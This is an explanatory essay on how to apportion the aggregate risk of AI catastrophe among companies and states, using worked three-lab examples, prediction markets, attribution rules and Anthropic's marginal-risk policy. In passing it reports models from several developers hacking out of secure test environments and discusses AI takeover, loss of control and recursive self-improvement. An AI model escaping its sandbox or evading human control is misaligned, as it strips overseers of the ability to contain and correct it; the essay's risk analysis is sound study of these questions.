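# Dividing the Risk of an AI Catastrophe among Developers and States

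## What is being divided, and why the division is difficult

The aggregate risk of AI catastrophe is the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a stated kind by a stated date, whoever builds or uses the system responsible. Researchers and journalists often call an estimate of this risk p(doom). Dividing the aggregate risk means assigning shares of it to particular companies, states or settings of use, either in percentage points or as fractions of the whole. If the aggregate risk is 10%, for instance, a company's share might be 2 percentage points, or one fifth.

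Knowing each developer's or state's share of the risk would be useful to a government deciding which developers to regulate first, to an insurer, or to a company that wonders whether the world would be safer without it. Researchers have published many estimates of the total risk from AI, but very few of these shares. Most of the methods for calculating them come from other fields, chiefly bank regulation, insurance and climate science, where people have long had to split a joint loss among its contributors.

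### What the total measures

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean human extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. These definitions can give very different probabilities. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a guess that, if AI systems did take over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and that extinction would be about 25% likely. On those figures, a 40% chance of takeover implies only a 10% chance of extinction by that route. An expert survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026) set much lower thresholds for catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

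Some of the most carefully defined recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. It asked the question for two futures. In the slow one AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median answers were:

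| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts gave a 62% chance to a smaller event by the end of 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

A developer's "share of AI risk" is a definite quantity only when the outcome and date are specified, because the shares change along with the total. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so a company whose mediocre software runs power grids could hold a large share of the 62% and almost none of an extinction risk. The date matters as much. Under rapid progress, the risk grows from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100, so roughly nine-tenths of it falls after 2030 (subtracting one median from another is not exact), and some of the companies that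 will be important by then may not exist yet.

### The dispute of September 2026

These totals reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

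Others had given numbers of that size before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These are three different events, though people conflated them in the public argument.

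Others flatly rejected the warning. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a doom loop, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but complains that nobody in the worried camp has explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing every last one. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, had told Fortune (2026) a month earlier that the chance was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing.

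Some of this disagreement is about words. Marcus's objection applies to extinction but not to Christiano's loss of control. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study that put sceptical and concerned forecasters together, found a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the groups on existential catastrophe this century. When the question covered a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%. In a survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave 5% to AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one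 way for AI to go badly wrong, so its probability should not be higher than the total, and no method can sensibly divide answers like these.

Differences in definition do not fully explain the gap between the estimates. Hubinger's figure is for a worse outcome than the Forecasting Research Institute's (the death of everyone, rather than a tenth of humanity) and a shorter period, yet it is at least double the panel's 5% for 2050 under rapid progress. Audience size does not show who is right either. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, whereas a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that true and false warnings can spread in the same self-reinforcing way.

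Another weakness of the numbers, Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, is that a single probability mixes chance with ignorance. In Lohn's example, you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. This suggests that the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, but it could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the three faces you haven't seen. Lohn proposes that experts split their opinion into three parts that sum to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert with the parts 0.25, 0.75 and 0 and an expert with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 would both report a probability of 25%. The second expert could still divide that 25% among companies to one decimal place, even though only 0.4% of that expert's opinion would rest on evidence.

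### Four questions a share may answer

Hubinger's 10% figure was for AI in general, but Coxon accused two companies by name: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Assigning shares of the general figure to particular companies requires deciding what a share should represent, and there are at least four possible answers.

One question is who will cause the harm. Answering it requires a forecast of whose system will do so, and even that can be unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions. In a case of malicious use, the criminals who build a weapon and the company whose model helped them are both among the causes of the harm.

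Another question is how much each company changes the probability of the harm, compared with a world in which that company didn't exist. The difference may be close to zero even for the company whose system does the damage, if a rival's system would have done the same a month later. AI companies already use a version of this reasoning, which they call marginal risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how some companies' safety policies allow them to relax safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

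Blame is a separate matter, because it depends on what people knew, what they could have done instead and what the rules required of them, none of which a probability measures. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the companies' reasoning with an analogy. Suppose your laboratory makes viruses more dangerous for research, and its poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless does not excuse you. The analogy works well for blame but less well as an objection to marginal risk, because with two independent 1% risks your laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points, almost exactly what it would add alone. The other laboratory's carelessness greatly reduces what yours adds only when the risks are large or have a common source.

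Last, a share might determine who should pay. Those to blame often pay, but a levy could also fall on whoever can afford it, or on whoever would behave better because of it. Extinction would leave nobody to collect damages, so any payment for that outcome has to be made beforehand. The duty to prevent harm need not be divided in any of these ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey, treats responsibility for mitigation as a separate question.

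### When division is easy

Suppose three companies pose independent risks of 1%, 2% and 3%. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 94.11%, so the aggregate risk is 5.89%. Adding the three risks gives 6%, which is slightly too high because it overcounts cases in which two or more companies would cause a catastrophe.

A company's with-and-without share is the aggregate risk minus what the risk would be without that company. Here the three shares are 0.95, 1.92 and 2.91 points, which sum to 5.78, almost the whole aggregate risk of 5.89. The company most likely to cause a catastrophe is also the one whose absence would reduce the risk most, and the reduction nearly equals its own probability of causing one. A regulator could use any reasonable method here and get practically the same answer.

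### Three labs in a race

Division stops being easy when the risks are large and the companies are rivals. *Marginal risk is BS* suggests that, with only three to ten developers at the frontier, one developer's marginal risk should naively be three to ten times smaller than the total. A reader disagreed in the comments with the following counterexample, with letters added for the labs.

Labs A, B and C each have an independent 80% chance of building a decisive AI system, meaning one powerful enough to settle humanity's future. Any labs that succeed are equally likely to be first. The first system decides the outcome, because if it is safe it prevents dangerous ones from arising later. Each lab's system has a 90% chance of causing disaster. The chance that all three labs fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%. Multiplying that by 90% gives an aggregate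 risk of 89.28%.

A second version changes one number. A and B stay at 90%, but C is a safer lab whose system would cause disaster only 30% of the time. Each lab is equally likely to be first, so the average chance of disaster, given that somebody succeeds, is 70%. The aggregate risk is 99.2% × 70%, or 69.44%.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and the commenter called the scenario oversimplified. It is useful because it shows three separate difficulties.

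Overdetermination occurs when several actors would each have caused the harm, so removing one changes little. In the first version, if A had never existed, B and C would still leave a risk of 86.4%, less than three percentage points below the original. Yet each lab on its own would pose a risk of 72%, and these three risks add up to 216%, which is impossible for a probability. The post now concedes in a footnote that its naive calculation overstated marginal risk because of overdetermination.

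Correlation means that the labs tend to succeed or fail together. The example assumes that they do not. Suppose instead that every lab's success depends only on whether current methods can produce a decisive system at all, and that there is an 80% probability that they can. The aggregate risk falls to 72%, and it would still be 72% with two labs or with one, so removing any single lab does not reduce it. The same problem arises when the risks are small. Take the companies at 1%, 2% and 3% again, and suppose that whatever triggers a smaller risk always triggers the larger ones too. The aggregate is then 3%. Removing the riskiest company lowers it by one point and removing either of the others leaves it unchanged, so two of the three points are not assigned to any company.

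Some correlation between real developers' risks seems likely, since they build AI with similar technology. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, noted in Nolan's report that models "from multiple developers" had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments. This is evidence that the models share a fault, but it falls far short of showing that a catastrophe would involve several developers at once.

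The remaining difficulty is that one actor's presence changes the risk from the others. In the second version, C sometimes finishes first in place of A or B. Without C the risk would be 86.4%, so C's presence lowers the total even though C's own system might cause the disaster. People at Anthropic make a similar argument about their own company. Coxon described staff there as "locked in a race to get there first" in the belief that no rival would act as responsibly.

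The calculation favours C only because it assumes that A and B stay at 90% whatever C does. More developers may mean fiercer competition, which may make each of them less careful. If A and B would have taken the time to bring their chance of disaster below about 72% without a third competitor, the world would be safer without C, even though C is the most careful of the three. A developer's departure can also change the risk from those that remain. If A closes in the first version, and its staff and computers go to B and C and raise their chances of success from 80% to 90%, the aggregate risk falls only from 89.28% to 89.1%. So anyone who computes a developer's share by imagining it absent also has to specify what its rivals would do and where its staff and computers would go.

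## Shares by whose system causes the catastrophe

A forecaster can avoid those assumptions by leaving every developer in place and estimating whose system will do the damage. A developer's outcome share is the probability that a catastrophe happens and that this developer's system causes it. If exactly one decisive system will settle the matter, the aggregate risk is a sum over all the actors who might build it:

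aggregate risk = sum of [P(this actor's system is decisive) × P(catastrophe, given that it is decisive)]

Each term in the sum is one actor's outcome share. In the second version of the three-lab race, each lab has a third of the 99.2% chance that somebody succeeds, or 33.07%. Multiplying that by 90% gives A and B 29.76 percentage points each, and multiplying it by 30% gives C, the safer lab, 9.92 points. The shares sum to the aggregate risk of 69.44%.

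Outcome shares add up to the aggregate risk because only one lab can be first, so no catastrophe is counted twice. The labs do not have to be independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that branches of a probability can be disjoint even when the mechanisms behind them interact, and that the multiplication rule does not require independence. If all three labs succeed or fail together and the aggregate risk is 72%, removing any one lab does not change that risk. But each lab still has an outcome share of 24 percentage points if each is equally likely to be first.

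### Who will be first

The first factor could be estimated from forecasts of which developer will reach advanced AI first. One is *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a market on the website Manifold, where people bet play money and the price of each answer serves as its probability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can.) In April 2025 the market's 51 traders gave OpenAI and Microsoft together 31%, Google 20%, Anthropic 16%, xAI 12% and governments 9%.

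The favourite varies with the date and the wording. According to The Information, two other Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the likeliest company to develop AGI first. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*, an article on a gambling site, reports that Polymarket traders overwhelmingly back Anthropic as this year's leader. The company that leads in 2026 may not be the first to develop AGI, let alone a decisive system, and anyone who treated these prices as interchangeable would get three different front-runners.

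Some wordings also inflate the shares of companies that like to make announcements. *Forecasting AGI* discusses a market that resolves when OpenAI announces that it has created AGI, and warns that the company might make the announcement for publicity. The price would then overstate OpenAI's chance of creating AGI, and an outcome share based on it would be too large.

The list of candidates also has to be complete, or some of the risk will not be assigned to anyone. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company* gave a 67% chance to a company whose primary product involves selling access to a model. The remaining third covered everything else, and few published forecasts give much detail about who that includes.

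### How safe each developer would be

Published judgements of developers' safety are relevant to the second factor, though they are not probabilities. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling very advanced AI and their research on the problem, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

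To turn these grades into shares, someone has to decide how much more dangerous an F is than a D+. The table below combines the April 2025 forecast with the July 2026 existential-safety grades, using two invented conversions from grades to probabilities. In the steep conversion, the chance of catastrophe if a company's system is decisive is 10% for a company graded D+, 15% for a D and 30% for an F. In the shallow one, the chances are 10%, 11% and 12%.

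| Company | Chance of being first | Grade | Outcome share, steep | Outcome share, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31% | D+ | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Google | 20% | D | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic | 16% | D+ | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| xAI | 12% | F | 3.6 points | 1.4 points |

xAI has the largest share under one conversion and the smallest under the other. Nothing in the grades favours either conversion. Another assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It is more detailed, but it assesses what the companies have committed themselves to on paper, which is further still from a chance of disaster.

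### Markets on the responsible company

A few people have bet directly on who would be responsible, without estimating the two factors. Manifold's *which AI company would be most to blame?* is about an AI system being responsible for the deaths of at least 5,000 Americans by the end of 2027. In February 2026, its 85 traders put Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US government, at 17%. OpenAI was at 14%, xAI at 13%, Anthropic and the arms maker Anduril at 10% each, Google at 7%, Facebook at 6%, DeepSeek at 5% and "Other" at 17%.

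The market is void if no such event happens, so its prices are fractions of the risk. Converting them into percentage points requires a separate estimate of the event's probability. If that probability were 1%, OpenAI's share would be 0.14 percentage points. The creator intended this, telling a trader who preferred a "no event" option, "I care specifically about the relative risk".

However, traders gain little by correcting a wrong price. Suppose Anthropic trades at 10% and you are sure the right figure is 20%. If you stake 100 units of play money, you expect to win 100 more if the event happens. If the event has a 1% chance, your expected profit falls to one unit, and you wait until the end of 2027 for it. The problem is worse in longer markets. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls it a classic problem that nobody thinks it worthwhile to lock up money for ten years.

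Manifold's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* runs until 2100. In May 2026 it had Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 48%, Google DeepMind at 35%, and xAI, a government or military lab, the open-source community and "another private company" at 28% each. Six other answers were between 15% and 20%. The 13 prices sum to 365%, which is possible because several answers can be right at once. Taken literally, they mean that traders expect between three and four organisations to share responsibility. Dividing each price by 3.65 would make them sum to 100% and give Anthropic 15%, but this would be fair only if every organisation were equally likely to share responsibility with others.

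Taking these percentages literally would be a mistake anyway, because the market had only nine traders. OpenAI was at 24% on Manifold a month earlier, with eight traders, so its price doubled on very little trading. Nvidia and Amazon, which mostly supply chips and computing power to other developers, were at the same 20% as Meta.

More trading would not fix the basic problem that nobody will be around to collect on a correct answer. Kendiukhov, who created the market, introduced it in the post *AI Doom Markets*, and a reply to the post describes such markets as "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's play money). Kendiukhov guessed Anthropic, because it seemed likely to be the first to set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Readers can examine that reason, which makes it more informative than the 55%.

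### Rules for attribution

Every one of these markets needs a rule for deciding whose system did it, and the rule can matter as much as the forecast.

The market on 5,000 deaths resolves to the company responsible for the first such event. Suppose A's product has a 20% chance of causing one in the first year and no chance later, while B's has a 20% chance in the second year. A's share is then 20 points, but B's is only 16, because in a fifth of cases A's disaster has already settled the market. If the market instead resolved to the company responsible for the larger disaster, and B's would be larger, B would have 20 points and A 16. A first-event rule therefore favours companies whose dangerous products come later by reducing their share.

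The creator also has to decide which deaths form an event. One trader suggested that software used by American health insurers to deny care might already have passed the threshold, and the creator replied that this was not discrete enough. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over such software, in which the families of dead patients allege that UnitedHealth kept using a tool it knew to have a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. Yet the same creator would accept a rise in suicides if several academic studies or journalistic investigations attributed it to AI. Slow, cumulative harm can therefore give a share to chatbot makers but not to the suppliers of insurers' software.

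An AI's builder and its user may both be responsible for the harm it causes. When asked about someone who puts Anthropic's coding tool in charge of a nuclear reactor and causes a meltdown, the creator thought Anthropic would probably not be responsible unless its AI had suggested the idea. Under the extinction market's much harsher rule for builders, the organisation that built the AI is responsible even if people used it as a weapon, unless the AI's role was trivial.

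The rules also conflict when one company builds on another's work. Manifold's *Who will release the first model to be credibly accused*, a market about at least 100 deaths, resolves to whichever organisation used the most computing power in training. If somebody adapts Meta's Llama 2 model and uses it in a violent act, the market normally resolves to Meta. (In November 2025 its 29 traders gave Palantir a 42% chance.) Under the extinction market's rules, whoever made the final version of an adapted model is responsible. If an AI designed the fatal system, the maker of the last human-designed system in the chain is responsible. If several systems jointly cause extinction, every organisation whose system was necessary is responsible.

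The three-lab example can show how far these rules move the shares. The probabilities are the same as in the second version, but now B made its system by lightly adapting a model that A had released. C had A's AI design a system without human involvement, and then C trained it.

| Who is responsible | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the final system | 29.76 | 29.76 | 9.92 | 69.44 |
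| Whoever spent most on training it | 59.52 | 0 | 9.92 | 69.44 |
| Maker of the last human-designed system | 39.68 | 29.76 | 0 | 69.44 |
| Every necessary contributor | 69.44 | 29.76 | 9.92 | 109.12 |

A's share ranges from 29.76 points to the entire aggregate risk, although the four rows describe the same events with the same probabilities. The last row applies the necessary-contributor rule to everything a system was built from, whereas the extinction market applies it only to systems that act jointly. The row also shows why prices under that rule can add up to more than 100%. Anyone who wants the shares to add up to the aggregate risk must assign each catastrophe to one party or split it among several.

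### Asking the labs

Developers know more about their own systems than traders do. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, one reader proposed that each lab publish its estimates of the risk, including the probability that an AI originating from that lab kills over a billion people. In the comment's made-up example, a lab puts the overall risk at 10% and the risk from its own AI in the next five years at 3%. The 3% is an outcome share, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the lab accounts for three-tenths of the overall risk, because the 10% has no date attached.

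Company leaders' best-known figures are for AI as a whole. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei put a 10–25% chance on things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole, without singling out Anthropic's systems. One reply to the proposal instead describes his 25% as the chance that "his technology" could end civilisation, which would make it Anthropic's outcome share.

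Another reader objected that a lab would lose customers if it alone published such a number. If OpenAI put the risk from its own AI at 10% while Meta kept dismissing the danger, businesses would prefer Meta, and regulators might pursue OpenAI first. The reply was that Amodei's statements had not obviously hurt Anthropic's business. This is weak reassurance, because customers can more easily overlook a chief executive's remark about AI in general than a company's official estimate for the product it sells. The original commenter suggested that labs could publish at the same time, though this might raise antitrust problems.

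Simultaneous publication would also let outsiders check whether the labs' shares add up to the total. If five labs each put the aggregate risk at 10% and the risk from their own systems at 1%, half of the total would have to come from somebody else. Perhaps they all expect a newcomer or a state to cause the catastrophe. More likely, each would be assuming that it is safer than its rivals think it is.

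Pressure on companies to assess their own risks has grown. In 2025, the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* covered a call for such assessments. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that the law require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Lifland (2026) supports the idea in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. But an assessment need not contain a probability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that a recent outside review of AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made no quantitative estimates.

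### When no single system decides

The formula assumes that a single system determines the outcome. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this: the first AGI may not be dangerously misaligned, and the catastrophe may come later, from a more powerful system or from misuse after the relevant actors and institutions have changed. In that case, even an accurate forecast of who will build AGI first is a poor guide to who will cause the harm.

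You can calculate outcome shares without identifying a decisive system if you treat each developer as a continuing source of risk and assign the catastrophe to whichever source produces it first. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments collect nearly the right numbers for this. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would cap it. In the proposal's worked example, three companies create a total risk of about 40%, or roughly 1% a month each. Over 18 months, three independent risks of 1% a month do compound to 42%, and with equal rates each company's outcome share is 14 percentage points. But 18 months is the proposal's figure for development at full speed. If the cap slowed the companies so that the same development took 30 months, 1% a month each would compound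 to 60%.

Those monthly figures would be hard to defend at present. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the same organisation, argues that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements", under heavy pressure to let development continue. An assessor who cannot tell whether a model is safe probably cannot tell a 1% monthly risk from a 2% one, a difference that would double a company's rate.

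Even with better assessors, a developer's safety would still depend partly on its rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger, in some cases citing what competitors do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of three identical labs. If they race, they have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 25 percentage points each. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, the chance is about 6%, or 2 points each. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the probability of catastrophe if a given lab's system is decisive is not a fixed property of that lab.

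Suppose competition from A makes C, the careful lab, cut its testing short, so that the chance of disaster from C's system rises from 30% to 60%. The aggregate risk rises from 69.44% to 79.36%. C's outcome share doubles to 19.84 points and A's stays at 29.76, although C's risk would have stayed at 30% without A.

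## Shares by comparing the world with and without one developer

A's with-and-without share is the aggregate risk minus the risk if A were absent. Unlike A's outcome share, it includes the harm that A does by making C less careful.

With A in the race and C cutting its testing short, the aggregate risk was 79.36%. Without A, C would test properly and have a 30% chance of causing disaster, while B would stay at 90%. The chance that B or C succeeds is 96%, and their average chance of disaster is 60%, so the aggregate risk would be 57.6%. A's with-and-without share is therefore 21.76 points. If A had no effect on C's testing, A's share would be 11.84 points, so the other 9.92 points are risk that A adds by leading C to cut its testing short.

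A government deciding whether to close a company needs to know how much the risk would change without that company more than it needs the company's outcome share. But shares calculated this way seldom add up to the aggregate risk, and each depends on a guess about a world nobody can observe.

### Removing the labs one at a time

In both versions of the three-lab race, suppose for now that no lab affects how careful the others are.

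| Lab | Outcome share | Risk without this lab | With-and-without share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab, first version (all at 90%) | 29.76 | 86.4% | 2.88 |
| A or B, second version (90%) | 29.76 | 57.6% | 11.84 |
| C, second version (30%) | 9.92 | 86.4% | −16.96 |

In the first version, the three shares sum to 8.64 percentage points, although the aggregate risk is 89.28%. The other 80.64 points are not assigned to anyone because of overdetermination.

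The missing points are counted when several labs are removed together. Without A and B, the risk falls from 89.28% to 72%, a drop of 17.28 points, which is three times the sum of their separate shares. Without all three labs, it falls to zero. A lab that looks only at its own 2.88 points will conclude that stopping is nearly useless, and if all three reason this way, they give up a reduction of 89.28 points. A treaty that stops every lab therefore reduces the risk by far more than the labs' separate shares suggest.

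### How a share becomes negative

C's share is negative because removing C raises the total risk. With C in the race, C has a 33.07% chance of being first. Without C, 29.87 points of that chance pass to A and B, and the remaining 3.2 points are cases in which A and B both fail and nobody builds a decisive system. Removing C eliminates the 9.92 points of risk from its system but adds 90% of 29.87, or 26.88 points, from A and B, for a net increase of 16.96 points.

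For any actor, the with-and-without share is its outcome share minus the extra risk that everyone else would pose in its absence.

C's share can be negative even if C is not very safe. As long as A and B stay at 90%, C lowers the aggregate risk if its own system has less than an 81.3% chance of causing disaster. A lab with an 80% chance of causing disaster could therefore claim, correctly on these assumptions, that it makes the world safer.

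This makes self-assessment unreliable. Suppose all three labs are equally dangerous, but each believes that its own system has a 60% chance of causing disaster and its rivals' systems 90%. Each lab would calculate a share of −7.04 points for itself. To catch the error, outsiders would have to notice that the three labs cannot all be the safest. Adding up the shares would not reveal it, because with-and-without shares, unlike outcome shares, don't have to add up to a fixed total.

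### When two actors are both necessary

With-and-without shares can also add up to far more than the total risk. Suppose terrorists could carry out an attack only by using one company's model to design a pathogen and another company's automated laboratory to make it, and the risk of such an attack is 2%. If either company were absent, the risk would be zero. Each company therefore has a share of 2 percentage points, which is 100% of the risk, and their shares add up to 200%. With five necessary companies, the sum would be 500%.

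The obvious candidates in AI are suppliers. If A, B and C all depend on a chipmaker that nobody could replace, the chipmaker's share in the first version is all 89.28 points, 31 times the share of any lab. This is an accurate guide to where a single intervention would prevent the most risk, though few people would call the chipmaker 31 times as much to blame.

### What the rest of the world would do

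In the examples so far, the remaining labs carry on exactly as before. The baseline is the assumption about what those labs would do, and where the missing lab's staff, money and chips would go. It can affect the missing lab's share more than anything about the lab itself. The next table applies four different baselines to the second version of the race.

| If the lab were absent | A's share | C's share |
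|---|---|---|
| The other two carry on unchanged | 11.84 | −16.96 |
| Its staff and chips raise the others' chance of success from 80% to 90% | 10.04 | −19.66 |
| Investors replace it with a new lab that has a 90% chance of causing disaster | 0 | −19.84 |
| The others have less to copy, and succeed only 50% of the time | 24.44 | 1.94 |

A's share ranges from zero to more than twice its original size, and C's share changes sign, even though the labs' own systems are the same in every row.

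The right baseline depends on the decision. For a regulator considering whether to close a lab now, the second and third rows matter most, because the lab's staff and chips would become available to rivals. If chips are the main bottleneck, rivals would absorb most of the lab's capacity and the closure would do little to slow progress. The last row is more relevant to whether the lab should ever have opened, since rivals would keep what they have already learned from it even if it closed now. A lab that pauses instead of closing keeps its staff and chips from going to rivals, at least for a while, and can go on publishing safety research.

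A developer's share also depends on whether the comparison removes one model or the whole company. If only one model is removed, the company can still build the next, so a company can pose a large risk over ten years even though each of its models adds very little to the risk from the models around it.

### How one lab speeds up the others

The last row of the table concerns acceleration, and a company that might be in C's position has published some evidence about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists several ways the company's own work may help other developers build powerful AI sooner. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's model, Claude, a technique called distillation. Trade secrets can leak, and rivals can infer promising methods by studying Anthropic's models. Commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and a company that reserves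 large amounts of computing power encourages suppliers to produce more.

Distillation is the easiest of these to observe. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This would show that the laboratories considered Claude worth copying, but not how much later their models would have arrived without it. They might have copied another American model instead, so acceleration can be overdetermined too.

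It is also not clear that acceleration always adds risk, and Anthropic gave reasons on both sides. Faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, less time to improve safeguards, and less time for governments to regulate. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It may also bring advanced AI while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could suddenly speed up. The evidence on distillation weakens the argument about democracies, because their lead is worth less if Chinese laboratories can partly copy it.

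Anthropic described these effects as "meaningful caveats" to its conclusion that the risks from its systems were low, but did not include them in its ratings. A with-and-without share would have to include them, and in the three-lab example they can outweigh everything else. If C's presence raised its rivals' chance of success to 80% from anything below about 52%, C adds to the aggregate risk even though it is by far the safest lab.

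Anthropic published another risk report in August. It repeated most of these points and added that other developers use Claude in their own AI research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and he thinks this effect is large for OpenAI in particular. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that around the same time Anthropic decided not to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best public one. Mowshowitz suggests that not wanting to accelerate others could be one of several reasons. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, but it still speeds up the company that owns it.

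A developer can also make its rivals safer. Anthropic argues that staying at the frontier lets it work out how to make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, offers some support for this. It counts 11 companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was the first of its kind when it was published in 2023. But a company can adopt a framework without becoming less dangerous. If C's example had brought A and B down from a 95% chance of causing disaster to 90%, the risk without C would be 91.2% and C's share would be −21.76 points. The size of this effect is a guess, as is the size of the acceleration.

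### Marginal risk in Anthropic's policy

Companies make a with-and-without comparison when they assess marginal risk under their safety policies. Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times, and the successive versions show how the reasoning has changed.

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) rejected the argument almost completely. Its definition of catastrophic risk did contain a with-and-without test, since it covered only damage that an AI model caused directly and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". But the company compared its models with a baseline of search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left out other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that the dangers of a rival's model did not make the same dangers acceptable in its own. It committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

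The one exception, as Williams and Freund recount, was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of the policy with government guidance published by the think tank IAPS, noted that Anthropic mentioned communicating with governments only in this narrow case. It argued that absolute limits on risk would be better than relative ones.

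The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider and no longer required a bad actor. By the May 2025 revision, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's justification was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

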